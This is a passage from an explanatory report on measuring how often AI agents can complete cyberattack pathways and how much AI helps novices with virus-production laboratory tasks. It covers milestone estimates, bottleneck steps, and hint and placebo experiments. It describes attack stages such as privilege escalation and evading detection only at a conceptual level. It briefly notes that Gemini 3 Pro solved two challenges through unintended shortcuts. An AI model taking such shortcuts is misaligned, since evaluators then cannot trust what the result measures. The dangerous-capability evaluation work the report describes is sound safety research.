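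| Analysis of food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa logic puzzle | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Changing a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | – | 46% | 58% |

The estimates were close to the true rates under the strict grading, where only one task's true rate was above the estimate's upper limit. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten tasks had rates above the limit. Two of those exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which is well within the error expected from 100 full runs. The other five are in the table, and some exceeded the limit by far too much for chance to explain.

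The milestone estimates were low because agents often reached the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order. Højmark and colleagues explain that a fixed list of milestones covers only some of the ways to succeed. Part of the gap may also come from agents that did the intermediate work correctly but failed to submit it properly. In both cases, the estimates understated how often agents reached the right answer, even though the researchers had chosen tasks to suit the method. They expect the error to be larger for tasks such as debugging a large program, where there are several sensible places to start.

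Some of Phuong and colleagues' tasks suit milestones better than others. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, presumably in that order. In another task, the agent had to sign up for an online service and install some software. The milestones put the sign-up first, though the agent could do either first.

The task of changing a program twice shows a different problem, which is that the estimate can depend heavily on the starting state. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and those seven solutions were poor. When the agent continued from them, it almost never passed the second milestone, which produced the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose by a factor of about 40, to 4.3%, so the agent must have passed the second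 milestone more than half the time from there. The strictly graded full runs gave 1%, which lies between the two estimates, but one success in 100 runs is too few to show which was closer.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent never passes a milestone, the milestone method can only give an upper limit. For this case, Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N*, which measures how much help the agent needs. Before each action, the model generates N possible actions. The evaluator sorts them from most to least likely according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received.

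Phuong and colleagues convert this help into a probability. If the expert picks the action in position i, that step counts as having a success rate of:

1 / (i × (i + 1))

The first action on the list therefore counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. The evaluator multiplies the values of the chosen actions over the whole task. Measured in bits of information, picking the first action takes one bit of help and picking the third takes about 3.6.

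The expert method counts a step as no better than 1/2, even if the agent would always get it right. Ten such steps give an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for an agent that never fails. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the agent only had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result. It succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method gave 0.4%, which is what eight first choices, each counted as 1/2, would produce. Across the ten tasks, the expert estimates averaged 3% while the true rate averaged 58%, and the estimates showed little relation to which tasks were easy.

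These averages came from only three guided runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step. Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still much too low.

A different formula wouldn't solve the problem, according to Højmark and colleagues. They imagine an easy task that needs few bits of help and a hard one that needs many. Each trivial step added to the easy task, such as printing a greeting, adds at least one bit but barely changes the chance of success. Eventually both tasks need the same number of bits but have very different success rates, so no formula could convert bits into the right rate for both. The guided runs can still help discover rare behaviour, and they work on tasks with no clear milestones. But an expert has to read many possible actions at every step, and the resulting number should not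 be used as a probability in a risk model.

### When the agent can try again

Phuong and colleagues' limit of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete attempt at the task, but someone who wants to cause harm can usually try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what we can learn about a campaign of repeated attempts from a "clean sheet", a record in which every test attempt failed.

The estimate depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under *full reset*, any failure sends it back to the beginning, so it has to pass every milestone in an unbroken run. Under *full retention*, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt.

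For example, suppose a task has four milestones, the agent passes each one 5% of the time, and it can make 100 attempts. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. Under full retention, the agent needs any four successes in 100 attempts, and it can expect five:

P(at least 4 successes in 100) ≈ 74%

Under full reset, it needs four successes in a row. The run of four could end at any attempt from the fourth to the hundredth, which makes 97 possible positions:

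97 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.06%

The exact figure is slightly below this upper limit. The same agent, with the same success rate at every milestone and the same number of attempts, is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed if it keeps its progress. If there is a single checkpoint, after the second milestone, and a failure erases only the progress since the last checkpoint, the chance of success is at most 3%.

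While success remains rare, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of success under full reset, where each attempt starts from the beginning. Under full retention, where each attempt starts from the last milestone reached, doubling the attempts multiplies the chance by about 16 if there are four milestones.

Real intrusions probably fall somewhere between keeping all progress after a failure and losing all of it. A stolen login may keep working after an attacker fails to use it on one machine, but a security team that notices an intruder may shut down every way in at once. An evaluator who doesn't know how much progress an attacker would keep should assume they keep all of it when setting an upper limit on the chance of success, because keeping progress never makes the attacker less likely to finish.

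### What forty failures can cover

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues return to the forty failures on "Implement paper" and ask how many attempts an agent could make while they remain 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. Under full reset, the calculation takes three steps.

First, they find the success rates that are compatible with the record, meaning those that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. If the rate is the same at every milestone:

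(1 − p)⁴⁰ ≥ 0.025, so p ≤ 8.8%

Equal rates also give the highest chance of an unbroken run, so no other compatible combination is worse. Next, they calculate the chance of passing all four milestones in a row at that rate:

0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,600

The unbroken run can end at any of B − 3 positions in B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

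The figure of 1 in 16,600 is lower than Phuong and colleagues' 1 in 2,700, but the two mean different things. The older limit comes from treating all success rates as equally likely at the start, then updating on the test results. The newer one comes from a procedure that wrongly passes a dangerous agent at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the agent's true success rates, provided the model's other assumptions hold.

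The limit of 169 attempts is slightly stricter than necessary. It is calculated as if the unbroken run could end at any position, but an agent in the middle of a run that will fail can't begin another. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185. At 186 attempts, an agent with equal rates of 8.8% would have more than a 1% chance.

Under full retention, the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts, which is also the number each model made at each milestone in the test. An agent with an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone per attempt has about a 0.8% chance of passing four milestones in ten attempts, and an eleventh attempt raises that chance above 1%.

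More testing helps far more under full reset than under full retention:

| Failures recorded at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

These figures all use the 1% limit and 97.5% confidence, and the full-reset figures come from the simpler formula. Under full retention, the evaluator has to test each milestone about as many times as the agent may attempt the task, which is hardly practical for an agent that can run day and night. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 recorded failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

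Partial checkpoints also affect which milestones the evaluator should test most. Suppose the agent keeps its progress after the first milestone but has to pass the other three in a row. If it passes each one 5% of the time and has 1,000 attempts, it is almost certain to pass the first, which takes 20 attempts on average. More tests of that milestone would add almost nothing to the case that the agent is safe. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the allowed risk is small and the number of attempts is large, the most efficient evaluator divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard to complete.

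### Are prepared states like the real ones?

All these limits depend on the untested transport assumption that an agent does no better at a milestone in real use than from the prepared state. Evaluators who only want an upper limit can accept a prepared state that makes the milestone too easy, because the result will then err on the side of caution. A state that makes the milestone too hard is dangerous because the calculated limit could fall below the agent's real chance of success.

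A prepared state could be too hard even if it was set up correctly. An agent that has worked its way into a network may have learned which tools work there, which passwords it has tried and how the company names its machines. In the test, the agent starts with somebody else's work and perhaps a short description. A prepared state can also be too easy. One agent did far better when it started from a human-written program than from its own poor one.

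Some tasks avoid the problem because every intermediate state is known. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the model receives a fixed strategy, so the researchers know the correct answer to every step and the input the next step receives if all earlier steps were correct. They can therefore estimate the success rate per step by testing a random sample of steps. An intrusion, however, has no single correct state at each milestone. Two attackers who have reached the third milestone may hold different logins, control different machines and have set off different alarms.

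Evaluators can partly check the assumption that agents do equally well from a prepared state and from one they reach unaided. They can do this at early milestones, which some full runs will reach. If agents that reach the first milestone unaided pass the second much more often than agents that start from the prepared state, the prepared state is too hard. The check is least useful for the last milestones, where evaluators need it most, because almost no full run will reach them if the agent hardly ever completes the task.

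### Shared causes, learning and other routes

The transport assumption must hold after every possible history, not just on average. It therefore fails if a single hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign, which is the extreme case of dependence between steps. If that factor favours the agent in 5% of campaigns, the true chance of success in 100 attempts is 5%, but the formula for full reset would still give an upper bound of 0.06%.

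Shared causes can also make the test record look stronger than it is. If a fault in the agent software caused all forty failures, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work on software reliability, which shows that multiplying across components gives no advantage if there is no limit on how their failures depend on one another. On that view, forty failures at four milestones show only that the success rate of one complete attempt is below about 9%, roughly what forty failed full runs would show.

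The limit also fails for an agent that learns from its failures. In the example with 5% success rates and full reset, suppose the agent takes notes and doubles its success rate at every milestone after the first 50 attempts. Its chance of finishing within 100 attempts rises from about 0.06% to about 0.5%. Forty short tests that each begin with an empty memory would not detect this improvement. Evaluators could let the agent keep its notes between test attempts and see whether its success rate rises, but the simple formulas would no longer apply because they assume a fixed rate at each milestone.

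The model also doesn't allow for skipped milestones or alternative routes. Højmark and colleagues' results show that this can matter even on short, orderly tasks, and large networks offer attackers many more alternative routes. When the two Astra models attacked Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let them skip the stage that AISI had expected every attacker to complete. If AISI had used the milestone method and the models had failed every test at that stage, their estimated chance of finishing would have been very low, even though they succeeded in every completed run.

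## Bottleneck steps

A *bottleneck step* is one that every available route needs and whose low conditional success rate limits the whole pathway. It holds an agent back however good the agent is at everything else, and an average of step scores can hide it. The stage at the outer machines wasn't a bottleneck on that network, because the router's fault gave attackers a way round it. If the models had failed every test there, AISI might have mistaken it for one.

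### Four easy steps and a hard one

Suppose a pathway has five steps and only one route. An agent passes four of the steps 95% of the time when it reaches them, and the other one 5% of the time. Its average step score is 77%, but its pathway success rate is about 4%:

0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.041

An agent that passed every step 77% of the time would have the same average and complete the pathway 27% of the time.

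Every factor in the chain rule is at most 1, so the product can't be larger than the smallest factor. A pathway therefore succeeds no more often than its hardest unavoidable step, whether or not the steps are independent. Improving the other steps achieves very little:

| Change to the agent | Average step score | Pathway success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 4% |
| Perfect the four easy steps | 81% | 5% |
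| Raise the hard step to 25% | 81% | 20% |
| Raise the hard step to 50% | 86% | 41% |
| Raise the hard step to 95% | 95% | 77% |

Perfecting the easy steps raises the average as much as raising the hard step to 25% does, but improving the hard step leaves the pathway rate four times as high as perfecting the easy ones. If the other rates stay the same, perfecting a step with success rate *p* multiplies the pathway rate by 1/*p*, which is 1.05 for each easy step and 20 for the hard one.

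The average also depends on how many tasks the tester happened to write for each step. If a suite has 38 tasks on the easy steps and 2 on the hard one, the same agent scores 90.5%.

Reporting the lowest step score alongside the average would help, but the lowest of many scores is often low by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 90% at each of 32 steps and it gets ten attempts at each, there is about a 90% chance that at least one step will score 70% or less. An evaluator who finds an apparent bottleneck should test that step again before relying on the result.

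### Ways round a bottleneck

In the data theft example, suppose the hard step is privilege escalation (3a) and the network offers no alternative. The pathway rate is 4%. Now suppose the network also allows credential access (3b), which the agent manages half the time. If it can try both, the two fail independently, and lateral movement is equally easy after either, the rate becomes:

0.95⁴ × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 43%

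The agent is no better at privilege escalation than before, but it no longer needs that step. If the hard step were lateral movement, which both routes require, the pathway rate would still be about 4%.

Repeated attempts can have much the same effect as a second route. If an agent has a 5% chance per try, 20 independent tries and no penalty for failing, it gets through the hard step 64% of the time, which raises the pathway rate to 52%. So whether a step with a low success rate is a bottleneck depends on how many tries an attacker would realistically get.

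An evaluator who wants to show that an agent can't cause some harm needs to test only the bottleneck step, because a low success rate there limits the success rate of the whole pathway. But the evaluator also has to show that there is no way around the step, which is usually harder than showing that the agent fails at it.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In their March 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the bottlenecks in real attacks before choosing tests. They started with a "basket" of typical attacks, modeled on the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation, so that they could track how far AI lowers the cost of each attack over time.

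The researchers chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malicious software, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks using previously unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites. They based the choice on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on databases of past incidents. The records of AI use show where attackers sought help, but the attackers may have been stuck at other steps.

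The researchers compiled a first list of bottlenecks from investigations of real breaches by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. They then checked the list with ten offensive security experts at Google, using thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat what the attackers achieved. They assumed the work would be done by a Google security expert of average skill without AI.

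Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
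| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The threshold is so low that if an attack's cost were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for 14% and all seven would be bottlenecks. The averages also rest on few cases, and including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

### The fifty tests

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 private CTFs, built by the company Pattern Labs, to test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. Some tested finding and exploiting a weakness, some avoiding detection, and others reaching a goal in a small simulated network. An agent could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

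They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model several generations old by now. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rates by skill group were:

- operational security (staying hidden): 40%
- malware development: 30%
- information gathering and reconnaissance: 11.11%
- vulnerability exploitation: 6.25%

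The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. They suggested that it did best at operational security because those tasks depend less on long sequences of commands without syntax errors.

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.08%, or about one success in 1,200, but this doesn't estimate the chance of completing an attack, because the groups are skills rather than the steps of one attack. An intruder may need to exploit weaknesses several times and has to stay hidden throughout. Each rate also averages over tasks of different difficulty from different kinds of attack, so none of them is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded.

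The rates are also very uncertain. If each challenge belongs to exactly one group, the only counts that fit both the percentages and the total of 11 out of 50 are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. For the group with one success in 16, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 30%.

### What cost shows and what it misses

A cost-based definition works even when attackers are unlikely to fail. A state's hackers might eventually get through every stage of an attack, so their success rates would show no bottleneck, but one stage may take so many months that it limits how many attacks they can carry out. Each stage's share of the cost also shows how much AI could save them at that stage. On the experts' figures, making weaponization free would cut the cost of an attack by 36% on average, compared with 3% for installation.

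Unlike success rates, the costs of an attack's stages are added together. If the most expensive stage became free, the attacker would still have to pay for the rest, so a single improvement can make an attack cheap only if one stage accounts for nearly all of the cost.

The definition leaves out the chance of failure. The experts estimated the resources needed to reach an outcome that the attackers had already reached. A step that takes an hour but at which nine in ten attackers fail would appear to need few resources unless the experts allowed for all the failed attempts. Such steps are also likely to be under-represented in a set of famous attacks, because attackers who fail at them rarely become famous.

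The experts' costs are also those of a skilled human. A beginner may be unable to complete some of those stages however much they spend. An AI system may struggle with steps that are easy for a person. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed because it used the wrong option in a command or invented one that didn't exist. An expert could correct these mistakes in seconds, so a survey of human costs would not have identified them as a bottleneck.

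### Passing the bottlenecks but not the attacks

Within eight months, Google's models had solved almost all of the hardest bottleneck tests. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard challenges among the 50, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both as intended.

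Google had expected these tests to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. One might require reconnaissance, then exploitation, then exploring the network, then a second exploitation. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. Google took this as evidence that the model was still below its threshold for severe risk, though it treated the earlier score of 11 out of 12 as a warning.

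The contrast might mean that Google's list of bottlenecks was missing something, such as the ability to plan across stages. But the scoring rule could produce a similar result even if the list was complete. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time. Given 200 attempts at each stage separately, it would almost certainly solve all four. But it would pass all four in one run only once in 10,000, so 200 attempts at the whole attack would have about a 2% chance of success.

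A best-of-200 score can hide a bottleneck, because even a step with a 5% success rate would count as solved more than 99.9% of the time. The score is informative about an attacker who can try a step 200 times, but most real networks allow far fewer attempts.

### When an early step hides the later ones

Tests of whole attacks can also understate an agent's ability at steps it never reached. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's Cooling Tower range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

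If every run of the whole attack stalled in the same place, more such runs wouldn't show whether the model can do the later steps. A few runs started from a prepared state beyond the IT sections would help.

A completed attack is much more informative about the individual steps. The pathway rate can't exceed any of the conditional rates, so it sets a lower bound on each of them. When a newer checkpoint of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, AISI also learned that the checkpoint could get through the industrial part in at least 30% of the runs that reached it, though with only ten runs the margin of error is wide. It is still unknown whether the April version could have got through that part.

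Testers can check whether an early step is holding an agent back by doing that step for it. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes a defensive test built this way, CyberGym-E2E, which contains 920 real flaws from 139 widely used software projects. The agent has to find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it without breaking the program. The strongest agents repair the flaw about 80% of the time when the testers tell them what it is. Success drops steeply when agents have to find the flaw themselves, which suggests that finding it is the bottleneck, though a shrinking one now that the newest models have reached about 60%.

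Giving an agent the answer to a step can also help it in ways unrelated to that step, such as by confirming that it is on the right track. An experimenter therefore needs a control to attribute an improvement to the suspected bottleneck.

### A hint and a placebo

The experiment by Shao and colleagues, published in August 2026, has such a control. They started from the problem, illustrated by Cooling Tower, that a task meant to measure one skill may end before the agent has a chance to use it. They call getting that chance *exposure*, and report how often agents get it as well as how often they finish the task.

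Their main task requires the agent to find a random value and use it later. It is meant to test whether the agent can hold on to information, so the agent counts as exposed only once the value has appeared on its screen. Trying to find the value isn't enough. The short, medium and long versions differ only in the number of actions required between finding the value and using it, which is 2, 8 and 20 respectively.

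Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15 of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, finished five of 15. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the value it needed to remember, so those failures aren't evidence of poor memory. It finished five of the six runs in which it did see the value.

Flash also found the value in four of five long runs, but in only one of five short runs and one of five medium runs. The length of the middle part can't explain this, because that part begins after the agent has found the value. With five runs of each version, the difference could easily be chance. An evaluator who looked only at completions might have concluded that the model remembers better over longer tasks.

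Shao and colleagues first tried to help the agent late in the task by reminding it of the value it had seen. Both runs got far enough for the reminder to help in only two of five pairs, so the researchers learned little about memory. Records of the failed runs suggested that the agent was going wrong earlier. It kept trying to log in to one service without a password when it should have been searching the network's web services, where the value was.

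They therefore wrote a hint that told the agent which services were web services and which was for remote login. The hint did not reveal the value, where to find it or what to do with it. They also wrote a placebo, a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content. The agent received either message after its second completed command. For each of 92 randomly generated versions of the medium-length task, one run received the hint, one the placebo and one no message. The researchers fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the statistical test in advance.

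A software fault spoiled five of the placebo runs, which left 87 pairs. The agent found the value in 83 runs with the hint and 57 with the placebo. In 32 pairs only one run succeeded, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. If the messages were equally useful, those 32 pairs should split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 390,000 experiments. Counting all five spoiled runs as successes wouldn't change the conclusion that the hint was more useful.

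The placebo may have slightly lowered the agent's success rate, since the agent found the value in about 73% of runs with no message. The hint still did much better than no message, with success rates of about 96% and 72% respectively on the pairs where the researchers could compare them.

The hint also raised the completion rate, from 64.4% to 94.3%. Runs that reached the value almost always finished, including 86 of the 88 that had been given the hint. Runs that get past a hard step without help may be better than average in other ways, but here the hint brought through many runs that would probably have failed. Those runs did just as well afterwards, so the runs that stalled seem to have lacked only what the hint supplied.

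### The same test on a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same 92 versions of the task and the same messages. They committed to the plan before seeing any results.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Found the value, with placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Finished, with hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
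| Finished, with placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished after finding the value (all runs) | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The hint had the opposite effect on the newer model, which found the value in 90 of 91 placebo runs but only 72 of 91 runs with the hint. The two messages led to different outcomes in 20 pairs of runs, and the placebo did better in 19 of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 25,000 experiments. The hint also seemed to lower the completion rate, but that difference could be due to chance.

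Gemini 2.5 Flash's bottleneck was finding the value, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash's was the steps after that. With the placebo, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 65.5% of runs and finished 64.4%, so perfecting every later step would have added at most 1.1 percentage points to its completion rate. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, perfecting the search would have added less than one point. Most of its runs failed after it had found the value, and it finished less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

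Shao and colleagues did not establish why the later steps had become so hard. The fixed set-up may have suited the newer model badly. For instance, it limited each reply to 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive command-formatting errors. If so, the failures would reflect the test's limits more than the model's ability to do the task. The experiment also covers one version of one artificial task and two models from the same developer, so it can't show how often bottlenecks move like this.

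The bottleneck can change from one model to the next, which is a problem for anyone who reuses a diagnosis. An evaluator who had learned from Gemini 2.5 Flash that agents need help telling services apart might have built the hint into the agent software to get the best out of later models. That would have made Gemini 3.7 Flash look worse at finding the value than it was. Evaluators need to look for the bottleneck again with each new model, even when the test hasn't changed.

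The researchers' other three tasks illustrate further ways in which a completion rate can mislead:

- One compared short and long delays before the agent reused a secret. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished four of five short runs and two of five long ones, but the long version also required the agent to find an extra route. All five long runs found the secret, and three failed to find the route.
- Another tested whether agents recover when their preferred approach fails. All 30 runs succeeded, so there was no bottleneck to find.
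- The last tested whether agents would retry an approach after an unclear result. None of the 20 runs ever got a second unclear result, because the agents generally switched to another approach after the first. The comparison that the task was built for never took place.

### Steps that the test leaves out

Checkpoints can locate a bottleneck only among the steps a test contains. Leaving a step out has the same effect on the result as assuming the agent always passes it. On AISI's undefended early ranges, for example, failing to avoid detection could never stop a run.

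Rodriguez and colleagues' cost table has a similar gap. Avoiding detection is necessary during most of the seven stages but isn't a stage, so it could never appear in the table as a bottleneck. They did identify it as an obstacle in their review of real incidents, particularly for malicious software, so they included tests of it. It is a plausible bottleneck for current models too, since scores on Irregular's evasion tests hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

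Suppose an agent completes 60% of its attacks on an undefended range, but only 10% of those completed attacks would avoid detection on a defended network. Its success rate on the defended network would be 6%, and even a perfect score on the range would raise that to no more than 10%. If a later version avoided detection half the time, its success rate on the defended network would rise to 30%, while its score on the range stayed at 60%.

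## Pathways that people and AI complete together

An AI system that can't complete an attack alone may still enable a person to complete one. A thief who can trick their way onto a network but doesn't know how to get higher permissions needs help with that step, and has little use for an AI that can do only the other steps. Completion rates on a cyber range don't measure this kind of help, because the agent works alone. The relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much better people with AI help do than people without it.

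### Sharing out the five steps

Suppose a person attempting the data theft completes four of the steps 90% of the time, but step 3 (getting higher permissions or another user's login) only 5% of the time. AI A is good at step 3 and mediocre or worse at the rest. AI B is excellent at everything except step 3. For now, assume that whoever is better at a step does it, and that nothing goes wrong when one takes over from the other.

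| Step | Person | AI A | AI B | Person with A | Person with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | 90% | 5% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 2. Discovery | 90% | 50% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 3. Higher permissions or another login | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 4. Lateral movement | 90% | 50% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Exfiltration | 90% | 50% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| **Whole pathway** | **3%** | **0.6%** | **4%** | **59%** | **4%** |

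A helps this person far more than B does, although B looks more dangerous on both kinds of test. B completes the theft about seven times as often as A, and its average step score is 77%, compared with 49% for A. But the person gains almost nothing from B, because B and the person fail at the same step. A does badly at nearly everything and still raises the person's chance of success from 3% to 59%.

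How much A helps also depends on who is using it:

| User | Alone | With A |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (5% at step 3, 50% at the others) | 0.3% | 6% |
| The person above | 3% | 59% |
| Expert (95% at every step) | 77% | 77% |

A multiplies the first two users' chances of success by 18, but the second gains about ten times as many percentage points. The expert gains nothing. A report of uplift therefore needs to describe the people it applies to and, if it gives a ratio, to include the success rate without AI.

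Real partnerships won't divide the work so neatly. The person and A have to hand over the work twice, before and after step 3, and if each handover works 80% of the time, their chance of success falls from 59% to 38%. The person may also not know which steps to delegate. Someone who gave A the whole job would succeed 0.6% of the time, less often than if they worked alone. When the AI gives advice instead of doing the step itself, the joint success rate can be higher than either's own rate if the person catches the AI's mistakes, or lower if the person follows bad advice on something they would have got right. Researchers can't calculate these joint rates from separate tests of people and AI, so they have to observe people using the AI.

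### A trial with 153 novices

The fullest attempt to test a whole pathway that people and AI complete together comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run by the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

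The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

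The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks. The counts for the separate tasks follow from the published rates, ratios and differences:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% (42 of 76) | 69% (53 of 77) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% (14 of 76) | 16% (12 of 77) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% (9 of 76) | 18% (14 of 77) | 1.54 |
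| All three | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

One fewer person achieved the main outcome in the AI group than in the comparison group. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Even the main outcome was not end-to-end completion. Participants did the tasks separately, without joining them into one workflow, and the researchers left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. In the terms used for AI agents, a participant who completed the core sequence had passed three single-step tests.

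### What so few successes can detect

The researchers had expected many more people to complete the core sequence, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. They based these estimates on assumed success rates for the three tasks. Multiplying those rates would have given 13% and 31%, but they also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would tend to succeed at virus production, which raised the estimates. The larger error was in the task rates. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning, and only 18% did. In a companion survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) came closer, with 12% and 27%, but they too expected far more people to finish than did.

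Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few completions, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Those changes would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% and 17%, respectively. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which this trial would have had only if the success rate itself roughly tripled, to about 20%.

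The trial is strong evidence against the survey's prediction that 27% of novices could complete the core sequence with mid-2025 AI. If that prediction were right, a result of four in 77 would be almost impossible. But if AI doubled a small chance of success, a trial of this size would probably miss it.

### Why the steps and the endpoint disagree

The results for individual steps look better for AI. Hong and colleagues divided the three core tasks and a fourth, measuring a sample, into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17 steps, which fits a count of the three core tasks alone. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

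The score of 21 out of 22 doesn't rest on 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reached a late step of a task also counted at every earlier step. If more of the AI group merely started a task, that lead could carry through most of the steps that follow. The researchers used a statistical model that treats each task as an ordered series of steps and compares how far people got. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

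That can be true even when the endpoint hardly differs between groups. Suppose 40 people in one group and 60 in another reach a late step that only one in ten passes, so four people finish in the first group and six in the second. The second group is well ahead at every step before the hard one, but no trial of this size could distinguish four completions from six.

The endpoint also depends on whether the same people pass each task. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who passed both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. In the internet group, five of the nine people who succeeded at virus production had also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

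This overlap is also why multiplying the task rates gives the wrong answer. If the tasks were independent, 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the AI group would have completed the sequence. The actual rates were much higher in both groups, presumably because some people were better at laboratory work than others. The internet group also had a higher rate than the AI group.

To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted one model to the results from all the tasks. The model includes an underlying skill level for each participant and treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42 at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 at the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

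The model's estimate of the relative chance of completing all three tasks with AI, compared with without it, is less than half of the 2.86 that cubing 1.42 would give. This is probably partly because 1.42 describes a hypothetical new task, while the real sequence includes cloning, where the AI group did slightly worse. People who pass one hard task are also more likely to pass the next with or without AI, which leaves less room for AI to help.

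The 1.42 estimate should carry less weight than a planned result. The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that completions were rare, and its interval includes no effect. The estimate also relies heavily on the easier work, since cell culture produced 95 successes, compared with 49 for cloning and virus production together. It therefore depends partly on the assumption that whatever helped people grow cells would also help them with the harder tasks.

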